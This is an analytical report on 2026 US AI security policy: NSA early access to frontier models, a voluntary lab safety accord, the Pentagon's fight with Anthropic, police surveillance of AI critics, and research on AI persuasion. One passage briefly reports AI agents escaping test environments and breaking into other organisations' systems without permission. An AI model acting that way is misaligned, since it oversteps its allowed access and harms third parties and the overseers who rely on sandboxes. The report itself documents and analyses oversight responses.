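Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns ordinary computer defence. Agencies must protect their own systems. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse, with help from the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

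Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified set of tests for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides when those capabilities are great enough to make a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The Commerce Department, whose renamed safety institute already tests models for dangerous cyber capabilities, had to be consulted on the overall design, but the director does not have to consult it on that decision.

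Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a company ask whether a model still in development would qualify, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The company and the government choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than its public release. News reports often counted from the public release instead. If a company planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government could have it from the beginning of September, three months before the public.

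The order also addresses the power Dwarkesh Patel feared most, which is the power to withhold a licence from a company whose model officials disliked. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This does limit officials, but only by preventing them from citing section 3 as authority for such a requirement. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the Defense Production Act remains as available to them as before.

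The order is weakest on what the NSA may do with the models. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable for both. Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, but the order does not settle whether the NSA may use its 30 days to find flaws for its own operations. A company could insist on ruling this out when it negotiates access. Outsiders would have trouble learning whether it had, because the framework was still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked Trump to publish it.

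### The September accord and its deadlines

Over the summer, the danger shifted from how people might misuse models to how models behaved during their own tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar incident.

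On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a two-page accord. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor them for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and ensure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor should both check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The accord created no legal duty, though its text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers might later adopt the measures. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

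The arrangement gives the security agencies no power to compel companies. Each company will hire its auditors, as it hires financial auditors, and they report to its board. People who worry about catastrophe have more reason to object to this arrangement than people who worry about surveillance.

The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Aschenbrenner and ControlAI reserve that term for AI far beyond human ability, but in federal usage it now also covers simpler tools such as spam filters. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the legal definition did not change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one for Congress to consider, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The episode partly confirms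 Patel's suspicion that officials can make a term mean whatever they like, since the president changed its everyday meaning by executive order, but only Congress can change its meaning in statute.

In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers; the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael; and the director of the government's personnel office. Putting Clayton in charge of dealing with a civilian industry is weaker evidence of a gain for the security establishment than his title suggests. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, so auditors and board committees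 are familiar tools to him.

The task force met the companies in early December and agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

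### How much the NSA gained

The American government wanted information about the strongest models before Mythos existed. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their test results, and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called parts of the June order "a rehash" of it, according to Eastern Mirror. But Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the earlier demand came mostly from people who had since left office. In Pakistan, by contrast, successive governments wanted much the same law.

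That makes the June order the best evidence in any of these countries that a warning about AI can cause a government to act. The order does not mention Mythos, but it concerns exactly the ability that Anthropic had announced eight weeks earlier, and an administration that disliked AI rules is unlikely to have written it for no reason. The evidence is limited, though, because officials may have known of other models with similar skills. Anthropic also expected those skills to spread soon, so if it had said nothing, an order would probably still have come, but later, and officials might have written it in the days after a serious attack.

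The warning that worked was unusual because it came with a list of flaws that engineers could check. It was not about extinction, and section 3 does not cover a model that resists shutdown or helps someone make a virus. The case therefore provides only a little evidence about whether talk of extinction helps the state gain security powers.

The order's term "advanced cyber capabilities" is narrower than the wording of the Pakistani and Turkish laws, but the threshold is secret, so outsiders can't check that it stays narrow. The order doesn't require the NSA to publish how many models it has designated, so it is hard to tell on whom the agency has used its new role. The order is weakest on review, because it creates no right that a company or citizen can enforce in court. It also has no end date, although any president can revoke it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order.

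A better response would have looked similar. Judging whether a model is dangerous to computer networks takes people who know how governments attack them, and many of those people work for the NSA. But the White House could have given the final decision to a civilian agency, with the NSA as its adviser, barred the use of early access for spying, and published the framework. These omissions are important, but the threat was real and the companies can still say no. On the public evidence, this is not capture, because the NSA gained a central position but little power to compel anyone.

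The German technology site Heise was more suspicious, describing the developers as "voluntold", a word for people whose superiors have volunteered them. Whether that is fair depends on what happens to companies that refuse the government, and the best available evidence is how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Before the dispute, Anthropic was selling Claude to the Pentagon and had loosened some of its terms for national security work. It kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

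In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*).

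On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal, determining that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic received the notice by email the following day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Hegseth's measures also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

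The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could have forced Anthropic to supply the military. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both essential and too dangerous to keep.

### The Pentagon's case

Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic* reports the government's position that it should be able to use an AI tool in any way it considers lawful. The principle behind this is serious. Voters choose the president, and Congress decides what the armed forces may do and pays for it, but nobody elected Amodei. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't tell an air force which missions to fly, and a country would be in trouble if each of its suppliers had its own foreign policy. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument for a national project.

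The practical argument is that a commander who has built plans around a model needs to know that it will work. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are open to interpretation, and the company and the Pentagon might disagree about them in the middle of an operation. According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Hegseth's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

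These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but poor reasons to stop a contractor from using Claude to write its payroll software. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere, since in May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

The phrase "any lawful use" also restricts agencies less than it seems to. American agencies can already buy a lot of personal data without a warrant, so much of what most people would call mass surveillance may be legal. Government lawyers have also stretched the law in secret, as they did for the NSA's telephone programme. Anthropic's prohibition mattered because it covered conduct that the law might allow. But if the law allows too much surveillance, a contract with one supplier is a fragile remedy,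 since the Pentagon can switch to a competitor without the same limits. The contract set a temporary limit, and Congress would have to set a lasting one.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge their use in separate courts. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, heard its challenge to the use of a defence procurement law and to Trump's order to all agencies. Petitions against the use of the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

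Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which suspends a measure while a case continues. The procurement law addresses the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found nothing in it to support the "Orwellian" idea that an American company could be "branded a potential adversary and saboteur" for disagreeing with the government, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports. Lin (2026) stated in the order that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to another supplier by lawful means.

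The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it considered the case, so Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon systems under that law even after a judge had blocked the use of the other.

Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gave her final ruling on 27 August, after a hearing in July. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying its actions as "slim". She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it the fair process that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty. She also found Hegseth's decision "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal test for whether an agency acted without adequate reasons. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but wrote that an empty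 appeal to national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Law & Crime. Anthropic lost only its separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

MeriTalk reports that the ruling permanently blocked the designation under the procurement law but again left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to contest the ruling, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

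On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a risk the act covers. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The two rulings are partly compatible, though they sound contradictory. A military department can reasonably worry about a supplier's restrictions inside its own systems, and officials can also use that worry as an excuse to punish the supplier everywhere else. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those contractors run for it, and protect Anthropic from the wider ban. As of early December, the dispute could still continue, because Anthropic had until at least 24 December to ask the Supreme Court to hear the D.C. case.

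Anthropic did better in court than most targets of security powers. It knew what the government had done to it, could pay lawyers, and won an injunction within a month. But the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed on 2 September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so even a victory there would have come after the removal was due to be finished.

### An old law and a new target

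The dates make it clear that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use. Hegseth asked for "any lawful use" in January, and named Anthropic as a supply chain risk only on 27 February, the day after it refused. The supposed threat consisted largely of that refusal.

The law's terms reached much further than the harm Congress had in mind. Patel associates the 2018 power with the danger of a hidden back door in Huawei equipment. A contract clause is a different problem because the buyer can read it before signing, but the D.C. Circuit's majority thought the act covered both. If that interpretation stands, any supplier that writes ethical limits into a military contract could face the same treatment, whether it makes AI models or drones.

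A fitting response would have been to end the contract and give the work to one of Anthropic's competitors. The government went much further, against a company that had publicly objected to surveillance of Americans. Excluding Anthropic from the Pentagon's own systems is defensible, and an appeals court has defended it. On the facts Lin found, the wider ban was capture, because officials used a national security claim to punish a critic.

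Warnings of catastrophic AI risk are hard to blame for any of this. Officials who want to coerce an AI company evidently already have the laws to do it. Congress passed the 2018 act before most legislators had heard of large AI models, and the Defense Production Act is much older. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions made Claude unreliable, and that argument doesn't depend on believing AI is dangerous.

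The case still gives Patel some support, because it closely resembles one of his own examples of abuse. But his examples involved laws on AI risk, and the Pentagon acted without one. The dispute is good evidence that a vague security law is dangerous in the hands of an official with a grievance, which is a reason to draft any future AI law tightly. It is not evidence that people who warn about AI gave the official the power he used, and the company he targeted was the one that had warned most loudly about the technology.

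### What "voluntary" means after March

Amodei signed the White House accord four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit. In December the company agreed deadlines with a task force whose vice chairs include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Anthropic had its own reasons to sign the accord, since it had asked governments in April to help assess the risks of its models and has long favoured outside testing. No public evidence shows that it or any other company joined the accord or the June framework out of fear.

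But every developer that sells to the government now knows what Anthropic lost by refusing. A company that declined to give the NSA early access would break no rule, and section 3(c) would protect it from a licensing scheme under the June order, but not from losing contracts or being designated under the 2018 act. A smaller but more immediate loss could come from the government's role in deciding which trusted partners receive a new model first, since those partners may be the developer's best customers.

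The framework would become a security power if agencies made participation a condition of federal contracts or treated refusal as a sign of risk. Either change could happen without a new law or a new warning about AI. Contract terms are often public, so reporters and competitors would have a fair chance of noticing a participation requirement. Agencies could keep their treatment of refusals classified until a company sued.

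## The surveillance of people who oppose AI

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because it knew what the government had done to it, but Americans whose complaints about AI end up in police files will probably never learn that they are there. Those files describe the danger as public anger and fear about AI rather than false information or a powerful model, so police can treat a person who warns about the technology as part of the threat.

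### A new kind of extremist

In May 2026 the magazine WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and fusion centers, set up after the September 11 attacks for federal, state and local police to share intelligence. The Miami Herald reports that WIRED got the documents through public records requests, but Tom's Hardware calls them leaked. If they were released on request, the agencies could have withheld whatever they considered sensitive.

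The documents describe a threat called "anti-tech violent extremism". According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, WIRED did not find the term in any public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism, which suggests that the category is fairly new. The New York police's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" within five years. The bureau said this could lead to big protests that turn into unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity", especially in big cities such as New York. The forecast is so hedged that almost nothing could prove it wrong, but it treats protest as the stage before violence, which gives police a reason to watch protesters who have broken no law.

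The category covers very different people. The New York bureau wrote about Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI that investigators have linked to several murders. Several fusion centers tracked town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centres in their neighbourhoods. Police should investigate murders, but residents who ask a budget committee about a data centre are taking part in local government.

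In Virginia, analysts warned that anti-government extremists who believed conspiracy theories might scout technology sites before an attack. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports that critics object to such documents because they count taking photographs, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations as suspicious behaviour. A local reporter would do all of these things, as might someone planning an attack. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that reports of suspicious activity are often vague and let officers "see what they want to see in the facts".

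### The Philadelphia bulletin

The Intercept, a news site, published one of these warnings on 1 June 2026, so outsiders can judge it in more detail. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, wrote the bulletin and sent it to police agencies across the country. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that the center's analysts thought domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers in the region.

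The bulletin dates from 4 December 2025, and about three of its 13 pages deal with data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The analysts relied on news articles, a journal article and DHS reports on public sources. They also cited social media posts, many of them jokes. One was a Facebook meme about bringing a "tannerite and gasoline" vibe to data centres (Tannerite is a brand of exploding target). Another referred to the "Butlerian jihad", a revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

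Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* describes a more serious exchange, in which someone on an anonymous image board asked how to disable an entire data centre. Other users suggested explosives and other methods of sabotage, then discussed how to avoid getting caught. Police had good reason to look into that thread.

The analysts admitted "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centres near Philadelphia and had only "medium confidence" in the threat, but they still predicted that extremists "will likely escalate their targeting". They also named three planned data centres that might attract protests, and treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so the phrase could cover a crowd heckling councillors at a planning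 meeting.

Opposition to data centres is also far too common to help police find an attacker. Gizmodo notes that seven in ten Americans, or well over 150 million adults, do not want one in their community. Even if every future saboteur belonged to that group, an officer would learn almost nothing from knowing that someone opposed a data centre.

A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, declined to discuss the document. He told the Inquirer that the center routinely analyses public information to identify threats and does not mean to label lawful speech as criminal. That reasonably describes what a fusion center should do, but a narrower alert about the image-board thread would have served the purpose without leading officers in other states to associate protest with terrorism.

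Security offices were reporting on protesters before the argument over AI began. Sledge and Biddle recall that fusion centers warned police about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on campaigners, including people who opposed fracking. Such offices now report on opposition to data centres too, and would probably have done so even if nobody had ever said that AI could cause human extinction.

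### What NSPM-7 tells investigators to look for

Ten weeks before the Philadelphia bulletin, President Trump signed *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), a national security memorandum usually called NSPM-7. It followed the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and also cites the 2024 killing of a health insurance executive and two attempts on Trump's life. Trump claimed that organised campaigns produce such violence and ordered agencies to investigate everyone behind them.

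NSPM-7 widens investigations of political violence mainly by extending them from the attacker to the people around him, though it creates no new crime and agencies must carry it out within existing law. Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which bring the FBI together with other police, must investigate anyone who recruits or radicalises others for political violence, as well as the funders, officers and employees of organisations that sponsor or help those who commit it. The Treasury must trace the money and advise banks on what to report. The tax authority must make sure that no tax-exempt group finances political violence, even indirectly, and refer any that does to the Justice Department. Such an inquiry could frighten away a charity's donors even if it found no wrongdoing.

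The memorandum also directs attention to what people believe. It lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads in the violence, and instructs the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations" that could help agencies prevent more of it. The text does not mention AI or technology, but opponents of AI can still fit the description, since many object to the power of large companies. Some of the posts in the Philadelphia bulletin came from what its analysts called an "anti-capitalist blog".

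Its list of "politically motivated terrorist acts" includes trespass and civil disorder alongside assault and threats of violence. Federal law defines domestic terrorism much more narrowly, as crimes that endanger human life and appear intended to intimidate the public or coerce the government. Campaigners who sit in an AI company's lobby and refuse to leave may be trespassing, but they are not endangering anyone's life. A court would probably distinguish this from terrorism, but an agent deciding whom to investigate might follow the list instead.

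The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that the memorandum puts civil society groups on Trump's list of enemies within. A defender of the memorandum can answer that its main instructions refer to crimes, and that a peaceful group has committed none. Innocence protects the group from conviction, but agents open an investigation before anyone has proved a crime, and the investigation itself can harm the group.

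No public evidence shows that NSPM-7 caused the Philadelphia bulletin or the other warnings about technology. Fusion centers were already writing about protesters, and the New York bureau's interest in the LaSota case can be explained without a presidential order. The memorandum matters more for what could follow such a warning, because it gives federal agencies a reason to investigate a group's donors and staff.

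### Critics as foreign agents

In September 2026 Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He was responding to calls for more government oversight from the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. About two weeks later he signed the White House accord with several of the same companies.

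He was harsher about ordinary critics, calling people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for their neighbourhoods "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, Klippenstein (2026) connects these posts with a Justice Department notice that appeared two days after the first of them. Klippenstein reports that, under the notice, people who further a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. He concedes that the notice identified no specific protests, so he is inferring from the timing that it was aimed at AI's critics.

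The inference is more plausible because Republicans in Congress had already asked for something similar. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that on 4 June leaders of the House energy committee urged the administration to investigate Chinese influence on opposition to data centres. Six days later Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for an investigation. According to Klippenstein, he complained that the department had charged nobody in the alleged network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. In July the Office of Representative Gooden (2026) published a request for the department to check whether AI advocacy groups were properly disclosing money from hostile governments.

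There is some foreign propaganda to investigate. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites a Chinese state television video and a China Daily article that blamed American data centres for rising electricity prices. But both outlets published under their own names, and people can see what they pay for electricity on their own bills. Cotton (2026) himself accepted that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources. The propaganda shows that China is exploiting the complaint, but it is very weak evidence that China created it.

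The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally covers people who act at the request of a foreign government, party or organisation, or under its direction or control, so it does not cover people merely because they agree with China about data centres. But a small campaign group may not know that, and could cancel a demonstration if it read the notice as Klippenstein did. It is unclear how widely the department will enforce the act. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) noted that the attorney general had signalled narrower enforcement in February 2025, while NSPM-7 pointed towards wider use.

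### Attacks on people and buildings

Some opponents of technology have turned to violence. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Altman was unhurt. According to *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026), the accused had reportedly suggested months earlier that people attack chief executives, and a manifesto attributed to him referred to setting an example for others. Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, found sympathy for the attack online, including a comment that it should happen every night.

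Around the same time, a shooting in Indianapolis was reportedly connected with a dispute over a data centre. Anarchists allegedly sabotaged electrical equipment near Bourges in France, cutting power to arms factories. Italian police detained a man in Rome on suspicion of planning terrorism inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who attacked scientists and others with bombs for 17 years. Earlier in 2026, a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity.

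These attacks make the Philadelphia analysts look less foolish, since their general prediction of more violence came true within months, but they don't justify the bulletin's method. None of the attacks Lubrano describes took place in Philadelphia, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that watching memes or council meetings would have prevented any of them. Nobody has a good count of such violence either. Lubrano notes that no comprehensive global database exists and that researchers have often put anti-technology attacks in other categories.

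When reporters asked about the documents, the FBI said it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes, or who threaten national security. That is the right standard, but the fusion centers that watched public meetings applied a looser one. No public account shows FBI agents targeting a peaceful AI safety group.

Lubrano supports better protection for executives, researchers and power networks, along with efforts to dismantle terrorist groups. He also warns governments against treating peaceful critics, including those worried about loss of control and existential risk, as extremists. He thinks this would help violent groups, which tell their followers that the system will never listen. That is plausible, but he does not measure the effect.

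Peaceful protest against AI continued after the attack on Altman's home. In July hundreds of people protested in San Francisco about existential risk from AI, demonstrating outside the offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Boguslaw (2026), who writes for the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

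Private companies also monitor opposition to AI. Boguslaw obtained a March 2025 document in which RANE, a corporate intelligence firm, offered to assess "anti-technology sector sentiment" for the federal energy regulator, six months before NSPM-7. Liferaft, a subsidiary of the security company Securitas, analysed thousands of posts and warned of a shift from "personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric". Boguslaw thinks the July protest would meet these firms' criteria for surveillance, but he does not report that any of them monitored it. The firms' interest is partly commercial, since clients who feel threatened are more likely to buy reports.

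The violence justifies guarding people and power lines and following up threats such as the one on the image board, but not keeping police files on residents who speak at budget meetings. The fusion centers used a warning about violence to extend their existing powers to lawful politics, though the term "anti-tech" gave them no new legal power. This is capture, but much milder than in Pakistan, where reporters faced prosecution for what they published.

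### AI as critical infrastructure

Accounts differ on whether a proposal to protect AI companies could add to this surveillance. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. American law uses that term for systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. Dams, hospitals and nuclear plants already qualify.

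The group argues that a flaw in one model could spread widely because so many banks, agencies and military units depend on the same few models. It points to the theft of model weights, corrupted training data, and sabotage of the electricity substations that serve data centres. It also cites an Iranian attack in March 2026 on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. No single company can defend against all of these threats. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a related complaint that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre.

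Under the proposal, one agency would coordinate the protection of AI and work with other agencies and companies on security standards. The group wants this to be CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, according to the news site CyberScoop. Companies would have to report serious cyber incidents. Intelligence agencies would assess risks to the AI industry and share their findings with it where the law allowed. The lead agency could also help coordinate the use of existing powers such as the Defense Production Act.

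In November, Boguslaw (2026) wrote in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that the designation would help AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange information on American citizens. The August report partly supports this claim. It asks for the designation and asks intelligence agencies to share information with industry, but it concerns foreign states, hackers and saboteurs, and does not propose monitoring protesters or exchanging files on citizens. Boguslaw cites unnamed sources for his central charge, that the designation "would serve largely to step up surveillance activities" against individual critics.

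Those sources may know something about the lobbying that the report leaves out, but readers cannot check how they know it or what they stand to gain. The charge about the designation's purpose is therefore unproven. The worry about its effects is better supported, because the Philadelphia analysts have already shown how concern for data centres can lead to a file on protest. If the government sent companies similar bulletins and asked them to report suspicious behaviour, each side could easily give the other the names of demonstrators.

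The security benefits do not require agencies to share information about lawful speech or assembly. A presidential memorandum could forbid that while letting them share details of hacking methods, stolen model weights and specific threats of violence. Without such a limit, the proposal would leave much to the judgement of the officials who write the bulletins.

### When a warning looks like a motive

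People who warn of extinction have a particular problem, because someone who sincerely believes that a company is about to kill everyone could decide that violence is self-defence. Lubrano describes anti-technology extremism as based on a belief that technology threatens humanity's security, including its survival. A safety campaigner may believe something similar about one technology, but the campaigner wants laws or an international agreement, while the extremist wants to destroy the technological system and may use violence to do it. An analyst skimming posts for alarming phrases could miss that difference.

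Fear of AI is a poor guide to who is dangerous, because people with no violent intent share it. According to ABC News, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. People who demonstrate outside his office have similar fears, and holding them is no more evidence of violent intent in a protester than it is in him.

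Avoiding talk of extinction would protect campaigners only a little. Most of the people in these documents seem to have been angry about data centres, jobs or electricity prices, and police watched them anyway. But the president has now singled out people who say AI will destroy the world, so such talk may be riskier than it was when the Philadelphia analysts were collecting memes.

The choice of tactics probably matters more. A group that blocks a company's entrance gives investigators an actual offence, and NSPM-7 lists trespass among the acts they should prioritise. A group that takes foreign money should get legal advice about registration, especially if a donor also directs its campaigns. Anyone who tells an audience that AI could kill them all should say plainly that attacking researchers or data centres is wrong. Such an attack would also fail, since other laboratories would continue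 the work and governments would have a much better reason to investigate everyone who shared the attacker's fears.

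## How large the disinformation threat has been, and what alarm does to opinion

Governments in Pakistan, Turkey and India justified new powers over speech by pointing to false information online. Whether they overstated the threat depends partly on how much false information changes people's beliefs. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence on that question, but less evidence on whether frightening people about a threat makes them more willing to accept restrictions.

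### The forecasts for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and claimed that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Many people expected that year's US presidential election to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, and US intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign operations that were already experimenting with AI.

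The fears seemed justified early in the campaign, when New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and that the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the major false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

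Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, taken from a list kept by WIRED. Schneier quotes their main findings in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. Half of the uses were not deceptive. For each of the other 39, they estimated that hiring a video editor, a voice actor or a Photoshop expert to make something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars, according to Reason, an American magazine. One video on the list featured a hired actor and used no AI.

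Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so they were judging their own forecast. Their list also leaves out any fake good enough to escape notice. At a few hundred dollars each, one video is affordable, but ten thousand different videos would cost millions. Their argument about demand is better. People often share a false story because it suits their side, so a crude fake may spread as well as a perfect one, and improving the fakes adds little.

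*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political influencers and consultants mostly used AI openly, or to promote a candidate, because hidden fakes carried legal and reputational risks. Journalists and fact-checkers had expected more deception. Such material can still do harm. One researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties, and an obvious caricature can do that without fooling anyone.

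Martini and Brodersen describe a wider review, of more than 1,500 publications, that also found no robust evidence for the common belief that disinformation is corroding democracy, particularly in the richer countries of the Global North. The qualification about countries matters because a rumour can do more damage where people are already fighting. The fake video of Pakistan's army spokesman circulated during a four-day war, when even a brief mistake could have been dangerous. So the forecasts for 2024 were much too alarming about elections in rich democracies, but their failure is weaker evidence about places where false stories lead quickly to violence.

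### Chatbots that argue

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed content such as images and recordings. A chatbot can also answer a voter's objections one by one. The best evidence on how well it does this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the team ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

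In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Talking to the AI changed ratings by about 13 points more than chatting with an AI about something non-political, and every group of humans changed them less than the AI did.

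| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last row covers the 43 who returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

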